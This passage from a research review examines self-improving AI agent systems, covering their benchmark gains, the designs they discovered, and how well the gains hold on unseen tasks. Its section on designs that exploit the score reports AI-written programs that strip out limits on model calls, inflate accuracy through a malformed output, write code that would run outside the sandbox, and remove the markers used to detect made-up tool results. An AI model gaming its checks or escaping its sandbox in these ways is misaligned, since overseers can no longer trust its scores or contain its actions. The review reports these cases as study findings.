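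### Testing an improved procedure in a new domain

To measure whether the procedure itself had improved, the researchers moved it to a domain that it had never seen. The new task was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems on a scale with four possible grades. They defined a measure called improvement@50:

imp@50 = test score of the best agent found in 50 iterations − test score of the starting agent

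The meta agent stays frozen during these 50 iterations, so the measure depends on how good it was at the start. From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most. They discounted a descendant's gain by a factor of 0.6 for each generation separating it from the hyperagent.

They then tested the edits to each hyperagent's two parts separately by undoing all edits to one part or the other. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

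| Parts carried over to math grading | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The evolved meta agents found far better graders than the initial meta agent did, given the same starting task agent and the same number of iterations. This is direct evidence that a self-modifying system can get better at making improvements, and that this ability carries over to a different kind of task.

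The size of the gain is less informative because the starting grader scored zero, again due to its output format. Almost all the runs gained either less than 20 points or more than 50. This suggests that much of the difference depended on whether the meta agent fixed the format problem. Testing both meta agents on a grader that already worked would show how much better the evolved one is at finding less obvious improvements.

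The benefit also shrank in longer runs. When the meta agent could keep editing itself for 200 iterations, runs that began with the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 64.0%, which was not significantly higher than the 61.0% for runs that began with the initial agent. The transferred meta agents had already reached 63.0% after 50 iterations while frozen, so the longer runs barely improved on that. Starting with a better procedure apparently only helped the runs reach a similar score sooner.

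*Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and reports that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations. The experiment compares procedures from only two stages, and showing continued acceleration would take at least three successive stages, with a larger gain each time.

The meta agents may have contributed to the flattening. One wrote instructions to attempt fundamental changes when more than five iterations remained, but only fixes and conservative adjustments in the last two. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of iterations, but it makes small gains at the end of a run more likely.

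In a further experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. It averaged 49.1% on tests across paper review and robotics, compared with 42.8% for random choice throughout and 53.2% for the hand-written rule. The differences were not significant. In every run the agents reinvented a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely chosen parents, but their elaborate versions didn't beat the simpler formula. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of agents to design optimization algorithms.

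### Rewriting the search strategy between iterations

Zhou's system, Hierarchical Self-Improvement, keeps the parts more separate. An "evolver" rewrites the scaffold that does the tasks, and a "meta-evolver" rewrites the evolver's strategy after each iteration. The meta-evolver's code never changes, so a faulty edit can't break the top level. All three components use DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model reasons at length when editing but not when doing the tasks, so longer reasoning during the tasks can't explain the gains.

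The tasks come from BALROG, a collection of text-based games. Each run had only five iterations of up to 80 steps each. The table shows average progress through the games as a percentage.

| Game | Starting scaffold | Fixed strategy | Editable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
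| NLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 18.9 | 33.1 | 41.4 |

With a fixed strategy, the average gain was 14.2 points. Making the strategy editable raised it to 22.5, with most of the extra 8.3 points coming from TextWorld and MiniHack. On three sets of puzzles from another game, BabaIsAI, which had separate test tasks, the two versions differed by less than four points in either direction.

The largest gain usually came in the first iteration. In Crafter, a survival game, the score that guided the search rose from 16.6% to 57.8% by iteration 4 and then fell. Much of that peak was probably luck, since the system tested each candidate on few episodes and the score on the final test was only 44.6%. On the hardest set of BabaIsAI puzzles, the best search score rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, 44.4% and 55.6%. These steps are weak evidence of steady progress, because each is one ninth, which would be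 one more solved puzzle out of nine. The final version averaged 36% on the test puzzles.

Runs with an editable strategy ended higher in most games than runs of the other version. This doesn't show whether the final strategy would outperform the original from the same starting scaffold, because Zhou didn't run the two strategies side by side as in the improvement@50 test.

### A few lines of written values

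A much smaller change to the procedure can also affect how an agent's results improve over iterations. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) added short value statements to the instructions of a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5. The agent spent 15 iterations of up to 30 minutes each improving a separate program for one task, rather than its own scaffold. Only its saved code and notes carried over to the next iteration.

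The four statements follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, in which openness to change opposes conservation and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Openness to change favors bold new approaches. One control group had a sentence saying the agent had no values, and another had irrelevant text of similar length. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product records and playing the number game 2048. Each combination of task and instructions had ten runs, for a total of 360 main runs, far more than in any other study of a self-improving agent described so far.

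Liang and colleagues measured the effect with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a run with a given value beats a run with no values, minus the probability of the reverse. They applied it to the final score on held-out data and to the area under the score curve, which is larger when scores rise early or end high.

| Instructions | Effect on final score | p | Effect on area under the curve | p |
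|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | <0.001 | +0.40 | <0.001 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 | −0.20 | 0.018 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 | +0.11 | 0.365 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 | −0.27 | 0.014 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 0.355 | −0.08 | 0.312 |

Leaving ties aside, an effect of +0.38 means that an openness run beats a run without values about 69% of the time. The effects on the area under the curve are about as large as those on the final score, so openness seems to have raised the whole curve, but this doesn't show whether it would also delay a plateau. The effect varied by task, and on the 2048 task openness scored slightly below the control.

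Letting the agent edit its own values didn't help overall. On one programming-contest problem, the openness runs got worse and the conservation runs got better, which shrank the differences between groups to about a third of their original size. The value statements grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task. As with the choice of parents in *Hyperagents*, letting the agent edit something did not guarantee that it would improve on a good human version.

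An agent's improvement can depend more on what it may edit than on the advice it gets. In one version of 2048, the main search engine was fixed and the agent could only tune settings such as search depth. Average scores barely changed over 15 iterations, whatever the agent's values, but they rose when the agent could rewrite the whole program.

### A reviewer that improves along with the coder

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes how the system judges its agents. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, combine the editable programs of Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing what to edit and test. For programming tasks, each program contains a coder, a code reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all three. The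 search proceeds in epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades the patches of every coder. The benchmark's own tests also count toward a coder's score.
2. The system meanwhile tests the other reviewers on a fixed set of patches with known verdicts.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best of these reviewers replaces the frozen one if its pessimistic score is higher.
4. The system deletes all grades that depended on the old reviewer but keeps the results of the benchmark tests. It regrades old patches only when it needs them.

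Without the deletion, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new reviewer took over, because the old grades outweighed the new ones.

Regrading could become very expensive, so each epoch is longer than the last. If the number of evaluations grows by a factor ρ between replacements, then regrading everything at each replacement costs at most

B + B/ρ + B/ρ² + … = ρB/(ρ − 1)

evaluations, where B is the total budget. With B = 800 and ρ = 2, the limit is 1,600. Regrading everything after every single evaluation would take 1 + 2 + … + 800 = 320,400.

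The main programming experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with GPT-6 Astra as the base model. The baseline was a similar search guided by the benchmark's tests alone. The two searches had similar scores after the same amount of computation. The baseline found no better coder for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine kept improving. Its best coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra in plain mini-SWE-agent.

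This is the clearest published case of a search continuing to improve after one with a fixed test had stalled. However, only one of the two systems has a reviewer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the reviewer change. The result also appears to rest on one search per system. Both scores are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a small test set. If it had 56 tasks, the lead would be four tasks. On Polyglot the lead was only 1.8 points (71.7% to 69.9%), though the leading system's search needed fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

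A changing reviewer can also guide searches for which no automatic test exists. For scientific writing, the system evolved paper writers and paper reviewers together. The evolved reviewers became stricter partly because the system rewarded them for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. A panel of four AI reviewers then judged the results:

| Writer | Search cost (million tokens) | Average acceptance rate (%) |
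|---|---|---|
| Baseline with a fixed reviewer | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, similar cost | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, best writer found | 221.8 | 40.5 |

One of the four panel members came from the system's own search, but the lead remains when that member is excluded, at 42.0% to 25.7% for similar cost. Spending five times as much on the search added only 1.7 points, well within the uncertainty of about 5 points. The changing reviewer therefore produced a better writer, but gains still diminished. No human reviewers judged any of the papers.

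Replacing the reviewer changes what the score measures, so points on the search curves from before and after a replacement can't be compared directly. In writing papers and proofs, scores drop at each replacement and then climb again, but part of the climb may just be the system rebuilding the evidence it deleted. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare agents across epochs only on a fixed test, where one exists, or by having outside judges score them after the search.

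### Merging edits without benchmark scores

ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate) searches without benchmark scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes one generation as follows:

1. The model reads the current agent's code and the history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one separately, always starting from the same parent.
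3. Simple scripts discard versions that don't compile, load or keep the required interfaces.
4. The model reads the surviving versions and decides which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with one another. It then writes a compatible selection into a single new agent.
5. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes stricter checks, such as whether it can call its tools. Otherwise the parent stays.

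Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two earlier systems that started from the same agent, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They averaged the scores over three runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| System | Score (%) | Task attempts during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
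| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |

ELITE came within two tasks of systems that had used these same 60 tasks to guide their searches. With a weaker model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, its score rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, compared with 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

After one DeepSeek run, the researchers tested every accepted agent. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates over the rest of the ten generations brought it to 86.7%, a gain of only three tasks. The score fell twice along the way, which the system couldn't detect. In the other five generations, either the system produced no usable proposals or the merged agent failed the checks.

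Merging had little to do with the first jump. Six of the seven separate edits in that generation scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own. It is unlikely that six unrelated ideas would each add about 20 points, so they may all have repaired the same weakness in the starting agent. The ablations also suggest that most of the gain needs no merging:

| Version | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|
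| Full ELITE | 85.6 | 3 |
| Test all seven edits on 30 tasks and keep the best | 91.7 | 1 |
| Let the model pick one of the seven | 83.3 | 1 |
| Make only one edit per generation | 81.7 | 1 |
| Write all seven proposals into one agent at once | 78.3 | 1 |
| Full ELITE without the scripted checks | 59.4 | 3 |

A chain of single edits gained 21.7 points even without scores or alternatives to choose from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's no-archive version, which also ignored scores, gained 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The newer model may write better edits, which could explain the larger gain, but the benchmarks, checks and starting agents also differ. Scores still helped, since testing the seven edits gave the best result on this benchmark, but the scripted checks were essential.

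ELITE improved more gradually in a run with a stronger start. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-SWE-agent as the initial scaffold, it began at 71.7%. Over ten rounds, the first accepted agent scored 73.3%, the third 80.0% and the sixth 83.3%. The total gain was seven of the 60 tasks, only one of which came from the first update.

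## What the discovered designs contain

Most of the code that self-rewriting systems produce is ordinary engineering. It gives an agent better ways to view and edit files, rejects obviously bad results, makes several attempts and picks one, or passes the results of earlier attempts to later ones. Some designs also assign roles to copies of the model or search through candidate answers. Few of these ideas are new, and separate runs keep producing the same ones.

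### Search procedures that GPT-4 wrote

STOP's improvers are search procedures, because their job is to find a better program with a limited number of model calls. Zelikman and colleagues print many of the improvers GPT-4 wrote, including some that the system never selected. This version of GPT-4 could not have copied most of the well-known scaffolds, because they came out after its training data ended in September 2021.

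The most common strategy was beam search, which keeps the few best candidates at each stage and works only on those. One printed program uses the model to generate ten rewrites at a sampling temperature of 0.9 (a high temperature makes the answers more varied) and keeps the best three. It then generates five less varied rewrites of each, at a temperature of 0.4. It keeps the best two from each set of five and returns the best of these six.

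Genetic algorithms keep a population of programs and produce new ones by combining and altering them. One version starts with ten programs. It makes each child by joining the first lines of one program to the last lines of another, then has GPT-4 improve the result. After adding ten children, it keeps the ten best programs and repeats the process for ten generations. This needs 101 model calls, while the main experiment allowed an improver five calls. Many other versions combined and altered programs without using the model. They replaced random characters with random letters, or cut two programs at arbitrary points and joined the pieces, which almost always breaks the code.

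Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program, so that the search can leave a dead end. If a candidate's utility differs from the current program's by Δ, and Δ is negative, GPT-4's version accepts the candidate with probability

e^(Δ/T),

where T is a temperature that starts at 1 and shrinks by 40% per round. A candidate that scores 10 percentage points lower (Δ = −0.1) has a 90% chance of acceptance in the first round. After four reductions T is 0.13, and the chance is still 46%. For scores between 0 and 1, this schedule stays far too permissive.

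The printed program also keeps no separate record of the best program it has seen. It adds the original program to the end of every batch of candidates, so in the first round a 10-point improvement has a 90% chance of being replaced by the original. The idea is clever, but this version would lose many of the improvements it finds.

Bandit methods take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". They balance options that have paid off against options that they have rarely tried. One of GPT-4's programs chooses which solution to work on next by the highest value of

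utility + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to that solution and N the total for all solutions. Suppose one solution scores 0.7 after eight visits and another scores 0.6 after two. With N = 10, their values are 1.46 and 2.12, so the program picks the weaker solution because it has explored it less. A second program applies the same formula to sampling temperatures instead of solutions. As printed, it would stop with an error in its first round, because it has no temperatures to choose from yet.

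GPT-4 also wrote a program that improves one function at a time. If a program has four independent parts and the model gets each right half the time, a complete rewrite is right one time in 16. Four attempts at each part produce at least one correct version of every part about 77% of the time. A much worse idea was a local search that made swaps such as replacing every opening round bracket with a square one.

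Three of these strategies resemble work published after GPT-4's training data ended. The beam search is similar to Tree of Thoughts, and breaking a program into parts is similar to Parsel, both from 2023. As far as Zelikman and colleagues know, all the work that used genetic algorithms with language models to improve prompts or network designs also came after the cutoff. They know of no earlier scaffold based on simulated annealing, although researchers had used that method to paraphrase text in 2020. The underlying algorithms are in textbooks, and GPT-4's contribution was to apply them, often badly, to a language model's answers.

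### Designs that exploit the score

Some edits raised the score without making the program better. Before the experimenters enforced the limits on model calls, most programs initially respected them, but the improver selected those that didn't because they scored higher. Later rewrites often removed the written limits for "simplification", and at least one tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance.

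Another improver reached an "accuracy" of over 1,000% on the parity task by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. The scoring code probably compared each of the 20 predictions with all 20 labels. About half of those 400 comparisons would match by chance, and dividing 200 matches by 20 predictions gives 1,000%.

Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 rewrites of a seed improver that ran code in a sandbox. In 0.42% of them, a simple text check found code that would run outside the sandbox. With an explicit warning not to change the sandbox setting, the share was 0.46%, not a significant difference. The reason given in the code comments was efficiency. The experimenters never ran these programs.

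The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar exploit in the separate run meant to stop the model from making up tool results. According to Sakana AI, an agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

### Roles and feedback in Meta Agent Search

The agents from Meta Agent Search have grander names than those from the other systems. The three best agents from the math run, the "Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture", the "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and the "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop", scored 53.4%, 50.2% and 47.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

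The meta agent chose these names, and they don't reliably show what is new in the designs. "Multimodal" normally means a system handles images or sound as well as text, but both GPT-3.5 and the math questions were limited to text. The second-best ARC agent is called the "Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement Agent", although the search doesn't train any model by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues renamed the third because its original name was confusing.

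Role-playing and feedback were also in the archive from the start, because the hand-designed agents in these runs included role assignment, Self-Refine and debate. The meta agent's prompt describes it as deeply familiar with the literature on agents and encourages it to draw inspiration from academic papers. Its instructions were the same in every run except for a description of the subject. A search set up this way is likely to recombine published methods, as the best ARC agent did with its five candidates and four critics.

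### The winning SWE-bench lineage

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues print the actual code changes. Six edits turned the starting agent into the best SWE-bench agent:

1. The agent checks its patch after each attempt. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent restores the original code and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The new prompt explains why the last attempt failed.
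2. The file tool can display a range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. A command called str_replace takes an old string and a new one. It makes the change only if the old string occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. This edit produced agent 24, from which many later agents descend.
4. If the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent keeps the last two messages and replaces the rest with a summary.
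5. The agent tries to collect three acceptable patches instead of stopping at the first. It runs the repository's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, on each patch. Another model call then compares the patches and test reports and picks one.
6. Later attempts can see the earlier patches, their test scores and the test reports. The agent submits the patch with the best test score and uses the judge only to break ties.

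The first check fits the projects used to guide the search. It counts a file as a test only if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_" or ends with "_test.py". Django and Sphinx, the source of the first 60 tasks, keep their tests in a top-level "tests" folder. The astronomy library Astropy, which supplies 22 of the other 140 tasks, keeps its tests in folders inside the package, so a patch that changed only those tests would usually pass the check as a real fix.

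The summary code gives the summarizer only the ordinary text of the older messages, so the results of earlier commands and tests are lost unless the model had written about them. This contradicts the code's description, in which tool results are kept unchanged for accuracy.

People had already written most of the parts of the fifth edit, which looks like the most inventive one. The starting code included functions for running regression tests, scoring the reports and breaking ties between patches, but the original workflow made only one attempt and never called them. The search found a good use for these functions, which is easier than inventing a judge from scratch.

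This edit also makes the agent use more computation on each task. After the first edit, the agent could make up to three attempts but stopped once it had an acceptable patch. After the fifth, it always makes all three. Some of the later gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from better use of the same amount.

The lineage's second dip must have come from the fourth or fifth edit, because the third edit produced agent 24 and the final agent beat all its predecessors. So either the summaries or the repeated attempts seemed to hurt performance when the system first tested them.

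### Two versions of the same editing tool

The code shows several ways agent 6's tool could fail, but the difference in tools may not explain the whole gap between agent 6 (23.3%) and agent 24 (40.5%).

| | Agent 6 | Agent 24 |
|---|---|---|
| How to request a change | Choose file, line or token mode, then supply a list of actions | Supply the old text and the new text |
| If the old text occurs several times | Token mode changes every occurrence | Returns an error |
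| Overwriting a whole file | Still the default | No longer possible with this tool |
| Extra check | Rejects edits that change the file's beginning or end too much | None |

The extra check is the most damaging part. It compares the file's first three lines before and after an edit, does the same with the last three, and rejects the edit if either set is less than 70% similar. If the agent inserts an import statement at the top of a file, the first three lines become the new line and two of the old ones. When all the lines are about equally long, the similarity is about 67%, so the tool rejects a normal edit. Adding one line at the end of a file fails for the same reason.

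The two tools came from different proposals by o1. One was for line-based or token-based editing with safeguards for the surrounding code, and it led to agent 6's tool. The other was to replace a unique string. (Judging by the code, the paper swaps the two proposals' headings.) A uniqueness rule protects the rest of the file more simply than a similarity check does, and its error message shows the model what to correct.

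This example shows how a search can test a good idea and see almost no benefit. A system that recorded only that partial file editing had been tried, with a result of 23.3%, might never have tried it again.

### The Polyglot lineage

Four edits produced the best Polyglot agent:

1. The agent makes up to three attempts and runs tests after each. It passes a summary of the results to the next attempt and stops once everything passes.
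2. The file tool gains line-range viewing, string replacement, insertion at a given line and an undo command.
3. Inserted text appears one line lower than before, and the error messages for invalid line numbers are clearer.
4. The agent extracts test names and error messages from the output, using separate rules for Python, JavaScript and Rust. It also reports progress since the first attempt and adds simple advice, such as to fix runtime errors first.

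The official tests stay hidden, so the agent has to rely on tests in its own working copy, such as those that it writes.

The code is uneven here too. The first edit counts passed tests by counting occurrences of "ok" in the output, so it also counts "not ok" and words such as "book" as passes. The fourth edit replaces this method for three of the six languages but keeps it as a fallback for C++, Go and Java. The damage is limited because the agent uses the test program's exit code, not the count, to decide whether an attempt succeeded.

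The third edit is presented in the code as a correction, but its benefit is doubtful. Text inserted at line 1 used to become the first line. Now it goes after the first line, so the insert command can no longer put anything at the top of an existing file. The edit is still part of the winning lineage, which shows that a successful lineage can inherit changes that are not improvements along with those that are.

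### The same ideas in separate runs

The two best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine started from similar code but went through separate searches on different benchmarks. They ended up with much the same features, several of which also appear in other systems:

| Function | Best SWE-bench agent | Best Polyglot agent | Similar designs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing part of a file | String replacement | String replacement, insertion, undo | SICA's diff-based editor, Live-SWE-agent's editing tools |
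| Several attempts | Three | Up to three | Five answers in Gödel Agent's best math policy, five candidates in the best ARC agent |
| Choosing a result | Test score, then a judge | Test results | Majority vote in Gödel Agent, example puzzles in ARC |
| Memory of past attempts | Patches and test reports | Summaries of test results | Hyperagents' summaries of earlier tests |

Group-Evolving Agents provides further evidence that designs recur, since all the important tools that Weng and colleagues identified also appeared in their run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even search rules recur, as the bonus for rarely chosen parents that Hyperagents reinvented resembles GPT-4's bandit formula in STOP.

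This agreement is weaker evidence because the runs were not independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the edits for both Darwin Gödel Machine runs and most of SICA's code. All three starting agents had the same crude file tool, so any competent programmer would have noticed the same problem. The designers' goals also pointed the SWE-bench run toward several of the other features.

### Known practice

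The editing tools especially resemble a human-made one, the file tool in Anthropic's hand-written agent, which has five commands: view, create, str_replace, insert and undo_edit. The best SWE-bench agent ended up with the first three and the best Polyglot agent with all five, under the same names. Much of the starting tool's description also matches Anthropic's word for word. Zhang and colleagues apparently started with a cut-down version of Anthropic's tool, and the search restored missing commands.

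Other discoveries also follow existing practice. The repeated attempts and revisions resemble self-consistency and Self-Refine, which were already standard when these searches began. SICA's symbol locator does what programming editors have done for decades.

The clearest exceptions are STOP's strategies, which applied old algorithms to a new problem before anyone had published the combination. Live-SWE-agent's tool for library records is new only in a narrower sense, because probably nobody had written that exact script before. None of the designs described here contains a general principle for building agents that wasn't already known.

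The searches are still useful. A system that can find and install known improvements without a programmer saves work, including the work of getting a known feature to work with a particular model. But a rise from 20% to 50% achieved by restoring standard features is weak evidence that the same process can invent better ones.

### How much of an archive is useful

About half the agents in the SWE-bench run never entered the archive because they could no longer edit code. Only six of the roughly 41 that entered belong to the winning lineage, compared with four of about 60 in the Polyglot run. In SICA's main run, roughly eight of the 15 new versions were dead ends.

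Of the stored agents, 85% on SWE-bench and 93% on Polyglot contributed no code to the best one. Some of these may still have good features that no later agent inherited. An agent's score isn't enough to tell, because most edits change the score by less than the uncertainty of the test.

Meta Agent Search sets no minimum standard for the designs in its archive. In El and colleagues' math runs with the full archive, the meta agent had to read discovered designs that were, on average, far worse than the best hand-designed seed.

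### What remains to be found

None of these searches found all the known improvements. SICA built a tool for finding where the code defines a name and apparently benefited from it, but the best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine has no such tool. SICA's named edits include no way to compare several complete patches. Someone could combine the two designs by hand, and a longer search or one that shares ideas between branches might do so too. Such gains would keep performance rising for a while without any new ideas.

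Some useful designs are not in the archives. Guo and colleagues' hand-designed system, which investigates each issue with tests and a debugger, beat Live-SWE-agent when both used the same models. In both Darwin Gödel Machine lineages, the edits mainly help the agent change files, repeat attempts and choose among results. Neither lineage adds a method for tracing the cause of a bug before the first attempt, and adding one may help more than another file tool would.

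A good test of invention would start with an agent that already has every feature in the table above, plus a symbol locator and a debugger. Any large gain would then have to come from something less familiar. The closest evidence so far comes from Gödel Agent's runs on the Game of 24, where starting with a strong hand-designed method led to small gains and an early plateau. Those runs covered only one puzzle and used a 2024 model, and newer models may be able to improve a strong agent in more ways.

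## Whether the gains hold on tasks not used to select them

A search tests dozens of agents and reports the one with the highest score. That score is usually higher than the agent's true success rate, because the search favors lucky agents as well as good ones. Tests on other tasks usually show that some of the gain is real, but the share ranges from nearly all of it to none.

### Why the best score is too high

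Suppose that 80 agents all truly solve 20% of tasks, so no edit has made any difference, and each attempts 60 tasks. The standard error of a score is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points. The best of 80 independent scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true level, so the top agent would score about 32%. The best-so-far curve would climb from 20% to 32% without any improvement.

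On fresh tasks, the top agent's expected score is 20% again, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. Testing every agent on more tasks from the start also reduces how much luck inflates the top score. The best of the 80 would score about 27% with 200 tasks each, and about 24% with 500.

It is cheaper to give extra tasks only to the leaders. If the top agent attempts 140 new tasks and the experimenters combine all 200 results, its expected score is

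(60 × 32% + 140 × 20%) / 200 ≈ 24%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its highest-scoring agents this way on SWE-bench. Its run also produced 80 new agents and started from a score of 20%, so luck alone would give a score far below its final 50.0%.

Luck can raise an agent's score in two ways. A model's answers vary between attempts, so an agent can do well once and worse when it repeats the same tasks, as the top agent from SIFT's search without a judge did. An agent may also have a tool that happens to suit the tasks in the test, and only testing it on new tasks can reveal this.

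A careful rule for choosing the final agent helps too. The Huxley-Gödel and Mendel Gödel Machines use a pessimistic estimate, which penalizes agents with few tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* includes enough detail to compare the chosen agents' scores during four Polyglot searches with their scores on the whole subset afterward:

| Search | Tasks the chosen agent had tried | Score during search (%) | Score afterward (%) |
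|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 14 | 71 | 77.9 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 35 | 91 | 93.2 |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | 50 | 84 | 79.7 |
| Without cross-lineage hybridization | 16 | 88 | 74.6 |

All four searches also produced at least one agent with a perfect score, but none of those agents had tried more than 15 tasks, and some had tried only two. The rule did not select any of them. The chosen agents' scores fell by only 2 points on average, though one fell by 13.

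### The full Polyglot benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but 30.7% on all 225. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain shrinks from 24.0 to 16.5 points.

The best agent's drop of 7 points is about one standard error for a 50-task test. Picking the luckiest of four or five equally good agents would produce a drop of that size. Some of the drop could also come from edits that suit those 50 tasks better than others. Rerunning the agent several times on the same 50 tasks would help separate the two explanations.

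The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks used in the search, so it is not entirely held out. If each agent's results on those 50 were the same in the full evaluation, the best agent solved 50 of the other 175 tasks (29%), twice as many as the starting agent's 25 (14%).

The same subtraction gives a rough estimate for two later systems. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| System | 50 search tasks | All 225 tasks | Other 175 tasks (estimate) |
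|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 24.0 | 16.5 | 14 |
| Hyperagents | 20.0 | 18.3 | 18 |
| SIFT, with Qwen3-Coder models | 22.0 | 11.1 | 8 |

By this estimate, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps about 60% of its gain, Hyperagents 90%, and SIFT a little over a third. The Hyperagents figures come from five runs and the others from one run each, so the ranking could easily change.

Testing on tasks not used for selection is especially important for the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench result, because the model that diagnoses failures receives the failed task's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand and found no memorized solutions, and they point out that the improvements also work on other tasks and with other models. This transfer is better evidence than the manual check, because a leaked detail about a Django issue would be useless in a Polyglot exercise.

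The most direct check would be a score on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks not used in the search, but the paper doesn't report one. The 200 tasks used in the search come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

### Other benchmarks and programming languages

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved only four more of the 225 tasks than the one that evolved on SWE-bench. Evolving on SWE-bench therefore produced nearly all the improvement that evolving on Polyglot did.

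Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. The 4.5-point difference from the starting agent is about one standard error on 200 tasks, so there may be no real gain.

This is surprising, because the Polyglot agent also has a string-replacement tool, and adding one brought the SWE-bench lineage to 40.5%. Either the tool's details matter a lot or another part of the Polyglot agent hurts performance in large repositories. Adding the Polyglot agent's features to the starting agent one at a time could show which explanation is right.

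Zhang and colleagues take the transfer in both directions as evidence of general skill. They also expect some specialization, because the two benchmarks require different kinds of work. They suggest running the search on a large and varied set of tasks to produce a more general agent.

Another search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. Compared with the agent from the search on all six languages, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python and somewhat worse at the other languages. It still did far better in those languages than the starting agent or Aider. This suggests that most of the useful edits concern how the agent works, not the syntax of any one language.

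### New problems for the Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether an improver developed on noisy parity problems could handle other problems. They gave five new tasks to one of the better improvers from the fourth iteration, without changing it further. The improver could see each new task and write a program for it, so the test measures whether its search method is useful on other tasks.

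| Task | Initial program (%) | Seed improver (%) | Evolved improver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| Maxcut | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

The largest gain was on 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Performance barely improved on quadratic assignment, the problem of finding the cheapest way to place facilities at locations. The average gain over the seed improver was 21 points, or 13 without 3SAT.

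The initial programs for 3SAT and maxcut scored zero, so any working program would have been a large improvement. Parity without noise is also very similar to the task used in the search. String grid distance, a task from a programming competition, is probably the most convincing success, because it is unfamiliar and the seed improver made almost no progress on it.

The comparison doesn't include the greedy loop that beat the seed on noisy parity. A simple program that used all its permitted model calls might have achieved part of these gains. The evolved improver's search method is clearly useful on other tasks, but it may not be better than one a programmer could write in a few minutes.

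### From math to other subjects

Hu and colleagues took the three best agents from Meta Agent Search's math run and tested them on four other benchmarks, including GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems in English, and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Three transferred agents |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 43.6 | 64.5–69.5 |
| GSM-Hard (math) | 18.0 | 27.6–31.2 |
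| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 70.4–71.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 62.4–67.0 |

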